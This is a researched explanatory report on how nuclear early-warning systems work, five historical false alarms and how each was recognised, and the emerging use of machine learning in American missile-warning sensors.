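# False warnings of nuclear attack produced by AI, and how communication between states has averted misunderstandings

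## How a warning of nuclear attack is made and acted on

Nuclear-armed states use early warning systems, made up of satellites, radars, computers and crews, to detect missile launches and report them to commanders. These systems sometimes produce false alarms, or reports of an attack when none is under way. The United States has had a number of false alarms, most of them during the Cold War, caused by technical failures and human mistakes. Artificial intelligence (AI) is not publicly known to have caused one, but armed forces are now bringing it into work related to nuclear warning, and outsiders can use it to fabricate reports and recordings.

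The central question is how a leader could come to believe in an attack that is not happening, and who could correct that belief in time. The leader's own officers may correct it by checking the alarm against other sensors and against what they know of the other side. The accused government knows whether it has launched anything, so it may also correct the belief if its message gets through and the leader trusts it. The officers' checks depend on instruments and procedures, while the accused government's message depends on working contact between states, and both depend on how many minutes remain.

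### From satellite to president

An early warning system is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to receive warning, decide on nuclear use and send orders. The American NC3 system is the best documented. It consists of perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

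*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs the timing of a response to Russian land-based missiles, which take roughly 30 minutes to arrive. Blair had served as an Air Force launch officer, but the schedule is an outsider's reconstruction.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the rocket exhaust and send data to the warning crews |
| 4 | Crews report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
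| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | A senior commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and crews confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves identity with a code; the Pentagon transmits the order |
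| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

The satellites' infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust during the four to seven minutes its engines burn. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the data go to three command posts at once: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

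Crews then have to work out what the data mean. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides this job into four steps. In surveillance, sensor data are collected and reported. Correlation combines those data with intelligence on potentially hostile events. In the warning step, crews read automated displays and speak to the sensor sites by voice link to check whether the information is valid. Assessment estimates how likely it is that an attack is in progress. For North America, that estimate rests partly on the personal judgment of NORAD's commander, so the written procedure leaves room for human doubt.

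Knight-Boyle interviewed Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, and Greg Weaver, a former official of the Joint Staff, about what happens after a warning. They described a conference in which advisers first try to confirm the event, more senior people join, and the president comes in if the others think it necessary. Signs of a massive surprise attack would probably bring the president in immediately. Advisers are also more likely to notify the president early, while the alarm is still uncertain, if there is already a crisis with the apparent attacker.

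The radars come late in this sequence. Five sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can detect long-range missiles about ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch point. They are central to dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physics, such as infrared and radar, should agree before an attack is treated as confirmed. The rule is meant to catch errors that affect only one kind of sensor, such as a glint of light that fools an infrared sensor or a fault in a radar.

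It is less clear how strictly the rule applies. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. This is hard to reconcile with Blair's schedule, in which crews report their confidence six minutes before the radars detect anything. The Defense Department says only that two sources help to clarify the situation and give the assessment the highest possible credibility. Most likely, dual phenomenology determines how confident the crews can be but does not prevent a warning based on satellites alone from reaching the president. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under severe time pressure might even order a launch before the radar data arrive.

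Estimates of the president's share of the half hour vary widely. Blair's schedule leaves about seven minutes between the briefing and the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) cites analysts who put the president's time at less than ten minutes. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* allows two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time officers need to establish that an attack is real. An issue brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives an upper limit of twelve. None of these figures was measured, and they rest on different assumptions about how long assessment takes and when the order must go out.

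Missiles launched from submarines leave even less time to respond. The Congressional Research Service puts their flight time at about half that of a land-based missile, and Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, puts the shortest flights at eight minutes. On Blair's timetable, a missile that fast would land before the briefing began.

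### Launch on warning

The hurry comes mostly from launch on warning, the practice of launching a retaliatory strike after detecting an attack but before its warheads land. American officials usually call it "launch under attack." Missiles in silos are fixed targets, and an enemy who struck first could destroy many of them on the ground. A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force, describes the idea as an answer to Soviet submarine-launched missiles aimed at the silos (National Security Archive, 2019). The Carter and Reagan administrations later wrote launch on warning into the national war plan.

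The president may decline to launch on warning. American submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, and in Blair's schedule they begin firing only 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads are already landing. The early deadline comes from the silo missiles and from the fear that an attack would kill the leadership or cut its links to the forces.

In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study required by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) advised keeping the ability to launch promptly. They argued that this ability makes an attack less likely because it complicates an enemy's planning. They also argued that the United States could reduce the danger of miscalculation by better preparing advisers and hardening its forces and communications. Other defenders of prompt launch say that a president would be unlikely to read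 an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and could always wait for more information.

Critics reply that a leader with a few minutes to decide and a confident briefing may not feel free to wait. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Sankaran quotes, thought that the system left the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors." Weaver, who defends much of the present arrangement, told Knight-Boyle that warning can reach very high confidence but almost never absolute certainty. The disagreement is largely about how people behave under pressure, and there is little direct evidence to settle it. Launch on warning fairly clearly makes a false alarm more dangerous, because a president who has decided in advance to ride out a first strike can believe a false alarm for half an hour without launching missiles in response.

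The warnings described so far are tactical, meaning that they come once an attack has begun. Strategic warning comes while an attack is still being prepared, and may come days ahead. It is based on intelligence about things like troop movements, the readiness of bombers or the conduct of foreign leaders. Some writers use the term more loosely, and Saltini and colleagues also apply it to warnings from the sensors that detect missiles. The main advantage of strategic warning is the extra time, and Chambers and colleagues recommended improving it, which they called "pre-tactical warning."

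But signs of preparation can be interpreted in more than one way, and false strategic warning has its own dangers. According to the National Security Archive, the commanders of American nuclear forces in the mid-1950s assumed that if they received strategic warning, they would have to send their bombers first. The war plan that President Eisenhower approved in 1960 included options for such a pre-emptive strike.

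### Russia and China

Like the United States, Russia keeps land-based missiles ready to fire on warning and runs a large system of Cold War origin under a single decision-maker. Unlike the United States, it inherited Perimeter, or "Dead Hand," an automated Soviet system for getting launch orders to the forces if an attack has destroyed the leadership. *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (Rautenbach, 2022) describes Perimeter as still in use. China has a simpler and newer system, which Saltini and colleagues think will let it adopt current technology faster. April testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), an American account of Chinese intentions, described a shift toward launch on warning, which Chinese planning treats as an "early-warning counterstrike." This is compatible in principle with China's stated policy of never using nuclear weapons first,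 because a state that launches on warning believes the other side has already fired, but a false alarm would turn the counterstrike into a first strike. Correcting a false alarm through contact between states may also be harder with China. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) records that China reportedly gave Washington little notice of a submarine missile test in July 2026.

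### Three kinds of software on the path

People apply the words "AI" and "automation" to programs that work in quite different ways, and the differences affect what can go wrong.

Fixed-rule software follows conditions that programmers have written down. American air defense used it from the 1950s, when a computer network called SAGE sorted radar data to find Soviet bombers. Today the rules are applied close to the sensors. According to Saltini and colleagues, the system generates an alert automatically when the data cross a preset threshold, such as one for a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, and other programs calculate where and when each missile will land. The rules can be wrong, and the software passes on bad data without flagging it, but engineers can afterwards find which rule or component produced the alarm.

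In machine learning, programmers supply examples and the software finds statistical patterns in them, rather than following a rule someone wrote. An image classifier, for example, learns from millions of labeled pictures. The obvious uses in missile warning are again near the sensors, in distinguishing missiles from other objects, and in combining data from several sources. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the U.S. Space Force in 2024, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for tools that would look for connections across satellite, radar and other intelligence data. Agahi describes the warning systems now in service as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the results. The public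 evidence shows that machine learning for missile warning is under development, but it is uncertain how much of it crews already use.

Language models learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. They could be used at the correlation step, to summarize intelligence, or at the briefing, as part of a decision-support system, which is software that gives a human an assessment or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Their characteristic error is the hallucination, a plausible but false statement. Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI into NC3 has begun, and cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the American nuclear weapons laboratories and their parent agency. This evidence does not fully support their conclusion, because the projects concern research and the testing of models for nuclear risks, and neither puts a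 language model between a sensor and a commander.

The military is open about its interest in AI. In remarks in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, STRATCOM's Correll expects AI to flag signs of change long before a human analyst could and to supply decision-support tools, while people keep the key decisions. Having a human in the loop means that a person must approve an action before a system carries it out. This requirement guards the last step between warning and action, but the person may still base that approval on what software reported earlier.

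### Where false information can enter

A false warning can start with the sensors. A satellite or radar can malfunction or misread something harmless, as Soviet satellites did in 1983 when they reported five American missiles. An adversary can also interfere with the data. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists AI-enabled disruption of sensor data among the threats to American NC3. Dual phenomenology, the practice of checking one kind of sensor against another, protects better against false warnings that start here than against those that start elsewhere, provided the two kinds of sensor are independent. A program that merged satellite and radar data before the crews saw them could corrupt both at once. This would be a common-mode failure, in which one fault makes supposedly independent systems err together.

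False information can also enter the warning process through intelligence reports. Cortino and Murphy list classified intelligence, field commanders' assessments and open sources beside sensor data as inputs to NC3's daily monitoring. Radar cannot check a report about another government's intentions. A false report that a rival was dispersing its mobile missiles would not trigger a satellite alarm, but it would raise officers' estimate of the base rate, which is how likely an attack was before any alarm arrived. A doubtful signal an hour later would then look more like a real attack.

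Material can also reach leaders from outside official channels, through television, social media or a telephone call. The president has to give a code before an order goes out, but published descriptions of the process mention no comparable check on what a president sees on a phone. Blair thought that even a genuine warning might arrive informally, if a STRATCOM commander on good terms with the president called the president's cell phone, although Kehler and Weaver insist that there is a formal procedure.

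A false public alert in Hawaii in January 2018 took longer to correct by text message than a missile takes to fly from Russia. Federal and state investigators later found that an employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken an unannounced drill for a real attack and sent out a live alert. Residents received a message that a ballistic missile was inbound and that this was not a drill. The military confirmed that it had detected no missile, but the agency took 18 minutes to send a correction by email and 38 minutes to send one by text message.

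## Past false alarms and how they were recognised

The crews of early warning systems have usually recognized their own false alarms much faster than Hawaii's emergency agency corrected its mistaken alert. Five of these alarms, three American, one Soviet and one Russian, come up repeatedly in writing about accidental nuclear war. All five involved older sensors and fixed-rule software, with no machine learning. The American alarms are well documented, including in congressional reports and declassified memoranda. Accounts of the Soviet and Russian alarms depend much more on participants' later recollections.

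These five are a tiny share of the total. Hart and Goldwater reported to the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that American duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings in 1979, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a more senior "threat assessment conference" followed, which happened four times between January 1979 and June 1980. Nobody had ever convened a "missile attack conference," the level at which the president would join.

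### The moon over Thule, October 1960

On October 5, 1960, the rising moon set off the alarm at the radar station at Thule in Greenland, which had been in service for less than a week. The station's four fixed antennas sent out two fan-shaped beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. The computer could estimate a missile's path and where it would land from the two positions at which it crossed the beams. The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject meteors and atmospheric effects, but the moon also returned an echo, and the software treated it as a target. Thule was also supposed to have tracking radars, which would have helped to filter out false alarms, but a spending limit had delayed them.

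The alarm reached level five, then the highest, at NORAD, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a study for the Air Force's Air Defense Command. NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC) both treated the alarm as false, according to Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, an official study from 1975. They did so because the computer had predicted no impact points. The moon also took 20 minutes to climb from the lower fan to the upper one, far longer than a missile would. Neither historian records any movement of forces in response or says how long it took to dismiss the alarm.

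Popular versions are more dramatic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* described airbases waiting for a red alert with their bombers poised on the runways, and *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) put the certainty of the warning at 99.9 percent. The two official histories include neither detail. They also omit the well-known story that an officer settled the matter by asking where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was and learning that he was in New York. Khrushchev was at the United Nations that week, so someone may well have raised the point, but Ray and Wainstein mention only the missing impact predictions.

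Engineers then stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer. Passing vehicles, test equipment and later satellites caused new false alarms, and the engineers had to deal with each cause separately.

### Test data in the live system, November 1979

By 1979 NORAD was testing new software on the same computers that handled live warnings. It had asked for a separate test system, but the request failed for lack of funds. On November 9, test data simulating a Soviet attack appeared on the live warning display.

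Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), this was a distortion, and nobody has fully explained how the simulation entered the live warning system. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that the staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

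The simulation was realistic enough that NORAD's operators could not immediately tell it was not a real attack. In *NORAD False Alarm*, the White House aide Odom (1979) passed on an account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter, which said the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The National Security Archive puts the number on the warning screens at 1,400. The same information appeared at SAC's headquarters and the Pentagon's command center.

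Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that the military had not activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces.

SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the satellites and radars as well as through NORAD, and within a minute officers there noticed that the direct data did not match NORAD's. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected none of the 200 missiles. Brown put the time from first alarm to firm dismissal at under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. The figures may differ only because they refer to different people's judgments.

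Brown's memorandum contradicts several popular claims. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that bomber crews boarded their planes. Crews did board their planes during the false alarm the following June, so writers may have merged the two events. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, and according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, *The New York Times* reported a "low level alert" at missile bases. Some units may therefore have reacted in ways that Brown left out, but a low-level alert is far less than a full one. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* says that Carter was alerted and given seven minutes to order a retaliatory strike, but nobody told him while the alarm lasted. When Senator Hart later asked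 why not, NORAD officers replied that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending filler messages. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. The chip came after the computers that analyzed the sensor data, so NORAD's own displays stayed correct while its messages to everyone else were wrong. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of outgoing messages.

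A first episode on May 28 lasted six seconds, according to the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and nobody acted on it. At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, screens at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later they showed more. SAC's officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The SAC display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens also showed submarine-launched missiles.

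SAC's duty controller sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The president's airborne command post taxied into position but stayed on the ground. Its counterpart in the Pacific took off after officers had found the warning to be false, and stayed in the air for several hours.

Officers at all the command posts disbelieved the screens within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, mentions displays jumping to counts such as 200 and 2,000.

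The incident still lasted about half an hour, because the officers kept looking for the source of the data. The Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew that nothing was happening. That step led to further precautions, including the flight in the Pacific. Budura also records that the Atlantic Command mistakenly reported submarine missiles during the conference.

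Engineers then installed software to catch a repeat of the error and ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause. On the afternoon of June 6 the false numbers came back. The new software did not identify them immediately, and bomber crews started their engines again. The internal White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the president's command post did not move this time. NORAD switched to a backup computer. The Defense Department's *False Alerts* (1980) reports that by August NORAD had suspended use of the main computer as its primary means of sending warnings.

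It is slightly less certain than most accounts suggest that the chip caused the failures. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests, but engineers from Ford Aerospace who examined the failures concluded that it was the cause.

The most famous story about these years is probably about the June 1980 alarm too. Former CIA director Robert Gates wrote in a memoir that a phone call at three in the morning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with news of 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and a third cancelled the warning a minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president. The National Security Archive's 2012 account placed this in November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. The later date fits better because the June alarm came in the middle of the night, Odom wrote that he had monitored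 its conference call, and 2,200 contains only twos and zeros, as did the numbers the faulty chip produced.

Gates's version, which came from Brzezinski, may also include details from an earlier event. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a real call to Odom on October 3, 1979, but that call was about a single missile.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

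The Soviet Union's early warning satellites watched American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would appear against black space rather than the bright Earth. Pavel Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) describes this design, which should have reduced false alarms from reflected light. But just after midnight in Moscow on September 26, 1983, sunlight apparently hit high clouds at an angle that reflected it into a satellite's sensor, and the software classified it as rocket exhaust.

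The screens at the control center outside Moscow showed one launch and then four more, all marked as highly reliable. UPI (2019) identifies the supposed missiles as American land-based Minutemen. No public record shows Soviet nuclear forces changing their alert level in response.

Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had to tell superiors whether the alarm was real. In later interviews Petrov gave several reasons for judging it false:

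- An American first strike would use far more than five missiles.
- The satellite system was new, and Petrov, an engineer who knew it well, did not fully trust it.
- Operators who were watching for missiles by eye had seen none.
- The ground radars had reported nothing. This was weak evidence in the first minutes, when real missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon.

Petrov also spoke of a gut feeling and put the odds that the alarm was false at about even. He made his decision in roughly five minutes and became certain only later, when the radars still showed nothing.

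Petrov told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that the alert had gone to the General Staff automatically, because the system had reported several launches in quick succession. This contradicts the common claim, which appears in Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), that Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Petrov's part was to telephone superiors and tell them it was false. The call mattered a good deal, but Petrov had no power to launch anything, and the people who received the call would also have had the radar data within minutes. Podvig doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched on the satellite warning alone.

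### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian radar near Murmansk was working properly and detected the rocket, but people misidentified it. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was larger than those the Norwegians usually launched, and on radar it resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

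According to Commonplace Facts (2015), a single missile caused alarm because its apparent path matched what the Russians expected at the start of a massive attack. They expected a warhead to explode high above them first and blind their radars with an electromagnetic pulse.

The warning went up the chain of command and reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that the nuclear briefcase had been used for the first time. The briefcase is a portable terminal that connects the president with the military command. Commonplace Facts writes that Yeltsin opened it to prepare to authorize a nuclear response. The known facts do not establish that purpose, since a president would also need the briefcase to follow an unclear alarm and talk to commanders about it.

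The crews kept tracking the rocket until they could see that it was not heading for Russia. In popular retellings, they had ten minutes to decide and used eight, but these figures may not be reliable.

### What exposed the errors

The table separates the kinds of evidence that were available while each alarm lasted.

| Alarm | Other sensors | Signs of a technical fault | Military or political context |
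|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | No other station of its kind yet in service | No impact points predicted (decisive) | Khrushchev in New York, if the story is true |
| NORAD, 1979 | Satellites and radars showed no launches (decisive) | NORAD's display did not match the direct data | Little recorded |
| NORAD, 1980 | Satellites and radars showed no launches (decisive) | Command posts had different numbers | No plausible sequence of attack |
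| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Radars showed nothing, but it was too early to expect much | New system of doubtful reliability | Too few missiles for a first strike (probably decisive) |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | No public evidence that they mattered | None, since the radar was working | A single missile seemed plausible |

Checking against other sensors settled only the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The sensors had worked correctly in those cases, so officers could compare the warnings, which had been corrupted by faults in computers and communications, with the original data from satellites and radars. In 1960, 1983 and 1995, the problem began with a sensor or with how people interpreted its data, and checking against other sensors did little to help in the critical minutes.

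Of the two NORAD failures, the one in 1979 was harder to detect. The other failure produced random digits, which looked wrong to experienced officers, especially because they differed between command posts. The 1979 failure showed a simulated attack that was designed to look real and appeared everywhere at once. Officers caught it quickly because they could check the sensors without going through NORAD's computers. Otherwise, they would have seen a coherent picture of a massive attack and had much less reason to doubt it.

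Judgment of context is less dependable than the story of Petrov suggests. His reasoning about the number of missiles was sound in 1983 but would not have helped in 1995, when the Russians had a theory of how a war might open with one missile. The political context in 1983 also made a real attack seem more likely, because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and relations with Washington were very bad. An officer who gave more weight to those facts could reasonably have concluded that the warning was real.

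There is no evidence that either side contacted the other during any of the five alarms. Washington and Moscow had no hotline in 1960, but by 1979 they had one, as well as a protocol on urgent nuclear messages that had been in effect since March 1977. American officers still resolved the November 1979 alarm with their own instruments, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev did not complain about it until five days later. In each case one country corrected its own error, so none of the five is an example of diplomacy stopping a war.

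### How close to war

Officials disagreed almost immediately about how dangerous the false alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. They considered the order to start the bombers' engines a sensible precaution, because aircraft on the ground have very few minutes to escape, and many more steps were needed before the United States could attack. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, saw more danger. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) said that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis," and in 1985 a GAO witness testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions."

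These judgments conflict less than they seem to. A premature reaction could mean bombers taking off without good reason. That would be dangerous, especially if the Soviet Union noticed, but it would still be far from a launch order.

Scholars disagree about why nothing worse happened. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, reviewed 37 alleged crises and technical incidents in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) and credited human prudence and working safeguards. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that safeguards cannot cover every accident a complex organization produces, and that such organizations are bad at learning from their accidents. Benoît Pelopidas, in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), warned against treating a good outcome as proof of control, since people may have survived a crisis because of things that nobody in charge was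 managing.

Tertrais has the stronger argument about the three American alarms, at least on the narrow question of how near they came to a launch. Officers had early evidence against each alarm, and in June 1980 the display made less sense as it became more alarming. An opinion article in Warrior Maven argues that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated, and points out that there had never been a missile attack conference. This is a fair point, because a process that starts with well over a thousand conferences a year and never reaches the president is filtering out a great many errors.

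But the American record supports much of what Sagan says about organizations. Before the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD had recognized the danger of testing on live computers but could not get the money for an alternative. After the alarm, it built a separate test facility for $16 million. Seven months later, it turned out that NORAD was sending line checks in the format of an attack warning and had no way to see its own output. The first software fix failed to catch the error promptly when it recurred three days later. Sagan also faults officials for blaming a chip or an individual instead of the system's design.

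Some people inside the government had similar worries. In 1979, Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. False reports were still occurring in 1985, according to a summary of testimony by the GAO.

Sagan's most important argument is that a false alarm might have been much more dangerous if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or an acute crisis in relations. A coincidence with missile tests was plausible. On March 15, 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, Soviet submarines launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and early data on one of them suggested that it might reach the United States. If the chip had failed that day, officers who checked the sensors for reassurance would have found real launches.

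Even so, they would have seen four missiles, not hundreds, so a disaster would have needed further mistakes. The difference would have been how quickly they could rule out an attack. Blair thought this margin of safety was shrinking, because safeguards such as waiting for confirmation of an attack weakened once launch on warning was in the war plan.

Luck is easiest to see in Petrov's case. An officer with a different background might have followed the computer out of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than the evidence justifies. Human judgment is a safeguard, as Tertrais could argue, and the Soviet Union had assigned a person to assess the alarms for this reason, but a safeguard that depends on which officer is on duty is not very reliable. Even so, another officer would not necessarily have caused a war. He would have wrongly endorsed the alarm to the General Staff,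 and it is uncertain what the generals would have done while they waited for the radars.

The 1995 alarm is the hardest to classify. Tertrais can point out that the crews worked out the trajectory in time and that Yeltsin did nothing rash. But the alarm came after the Cold War, when an American surprise attack was hard to believe in. Pelopidas asks whether the same sequence would have ended as well in September 1983, and we cannot tell from the facts of 1995.

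Five safe outcomes are also weak evidence about a small risk. Suppose that every alarm of this seriousness carried a 5 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, which would be intolerably high. The chance of avoiding war in all five cases would still be about 77 percent (0.95^5). The five cases therefore show that false alarms do not usually lead to disaster, but we cannot tell from them whether the system is very safe or would fail every few decades. The details of each case are more informative than the count, but they are thinnest for the Soviet Union and Russia, where the important records are still secret.

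A danger that gets less attention is that crews could miss a real attack during a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews of June 1980, who did well at dismissing bad data, could have recognized a real attack that arrived in the middle of it. They noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts after everyone had agreed that the data were wrong.

The alarm of October 3, 1979, raises the same doubt. A radar on the West Coast reported with high confidence that a submarine missile would land off Oregon, but it had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the duty officer should technically have brought Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs into an emergency call. The officers at the Pentagon considered doing so but hesitated. The hesitation did no harm because there was no missile,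 but Odom had estimated only four or five minutes before impact.

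## Machine learning in missile warning sensors

The radar alarm of October 1979 occurred because the system put a real object, the old rocket body, in the wrong category. Machine learning is good at sorting objects into categories when it has many examples to learn from. The U.S. Space Force, which runs the American warning satellites and radars, has been working on it for missile warning since at least 2022. Machine learning will probably reduce routine false readings, but it is much less clear that it will prevent the rare, convincing false alarm that could reach a president.

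### What the United States is using and developing

The project with the most published detail is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. A track is a series of sensor readings that software has linked as the path of one object, and a false track looks like a missile's path but is not one. A Space Force article, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), reported a workload of more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Crews dismiss nearly all of these as routine, so they are false alarms in a much weaker sense than those of the Cold War. The real events are presumably tests, space launches and missiles fired in regional wars.

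The software uses dozens of features of each track, such as its speed, to classify it in real time as real or false. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it removed 80 percent of the false ones without discarding any real event. At that rate, the 1,200 false tracks for each real event would fall to 240.

In January 2024, Northrop Grumman was refining the software for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a group of American missile warning satellites. The Space Force expected to accept it by early 2025, but it is not publicly clear whether it did. Published descriptions differ on whether the software would hide doubtful tracks or only label them. Sodders writes that it would reduce the number of false events shown to operators. John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told C4ISRNET that it would still show a doubtful track to the operator, with a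 note that it did not look like a real missile. Labeling lets the crew catch a real missile that the software has misjudged, which they would never see if the software hid the track, but it leaves them just as many tracks to check.

There is better evidence that machine learning is already in use in another part of the system, the software that processes satellite data. On September 23, 2025, a warning squadron in Colorado accepted new software for this purpose, part of a program called FORGE. Its developer, SciTec (2025), advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack" and said that this was dramatically increasing the system's sensitivity. Space Operations Command, which runs the squadron, and Space Systems Command, which buys the equipment, promised more speed and accuracy in their announcements but did not mention AI. The claim therefore rests on the company that sells the software, which gave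 no figures for detections or false alarms. It is probably true in some form, because machine learning is a standard tool for processing images, but "throughout the stack" is too vague to show what the software uses it for.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, took proposals for its more ambitious project until September 24, 2026. DIU's official notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, calls for software that merges live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and displays the result within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two. Each alert would carry a confidence score and could go to an analyst who takes part in each decision, to a person who only supervises, or straight into an automated process.

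DIU does not mention nuclear command in the notice. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project mainly as a tool for missile defense, where operators have to decide quickly when to fire scarce interceptors. No contract appears to have been publicly announced by early December 2026, and neither STRATCOM nor the Space Force appears to have said whether it would use the software.

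Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to its use in planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. The FORGE announcement is compatible with this judgment because the same satellites serve nuclear warning, missile defense and battlefield intelligence, so AI can enter nuclear warning through programs that the Pentagon pursues largely for other reasons. The examples in the Space Force's AI framework include systems that help missile warning operators identify threats, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders also want AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense.

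### From a heat signal to an alarm

A classifier is software that assigns things to categories. In a simplified version of satellite warning, the satellite repeatedly takes infrared images of the Earth. Software picks out spots that are brighter than their surroundings and joins spots from successive images into tracks. It calculates features of each track, and the classifier combines them into a score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means the track more closely resembles a missile's.

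The software learns the formula for this score from past tracks, each labeled real or false. It adjusts the weight of each feature until its scores match the labels as closely as possible, though the match is never perfect. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, points out that properties such as brightness and size are matters of degree, and that the data available during an alarm are usually vague and incomplete. The software will therefore give some missiles low scores and some harmless objects high ones.

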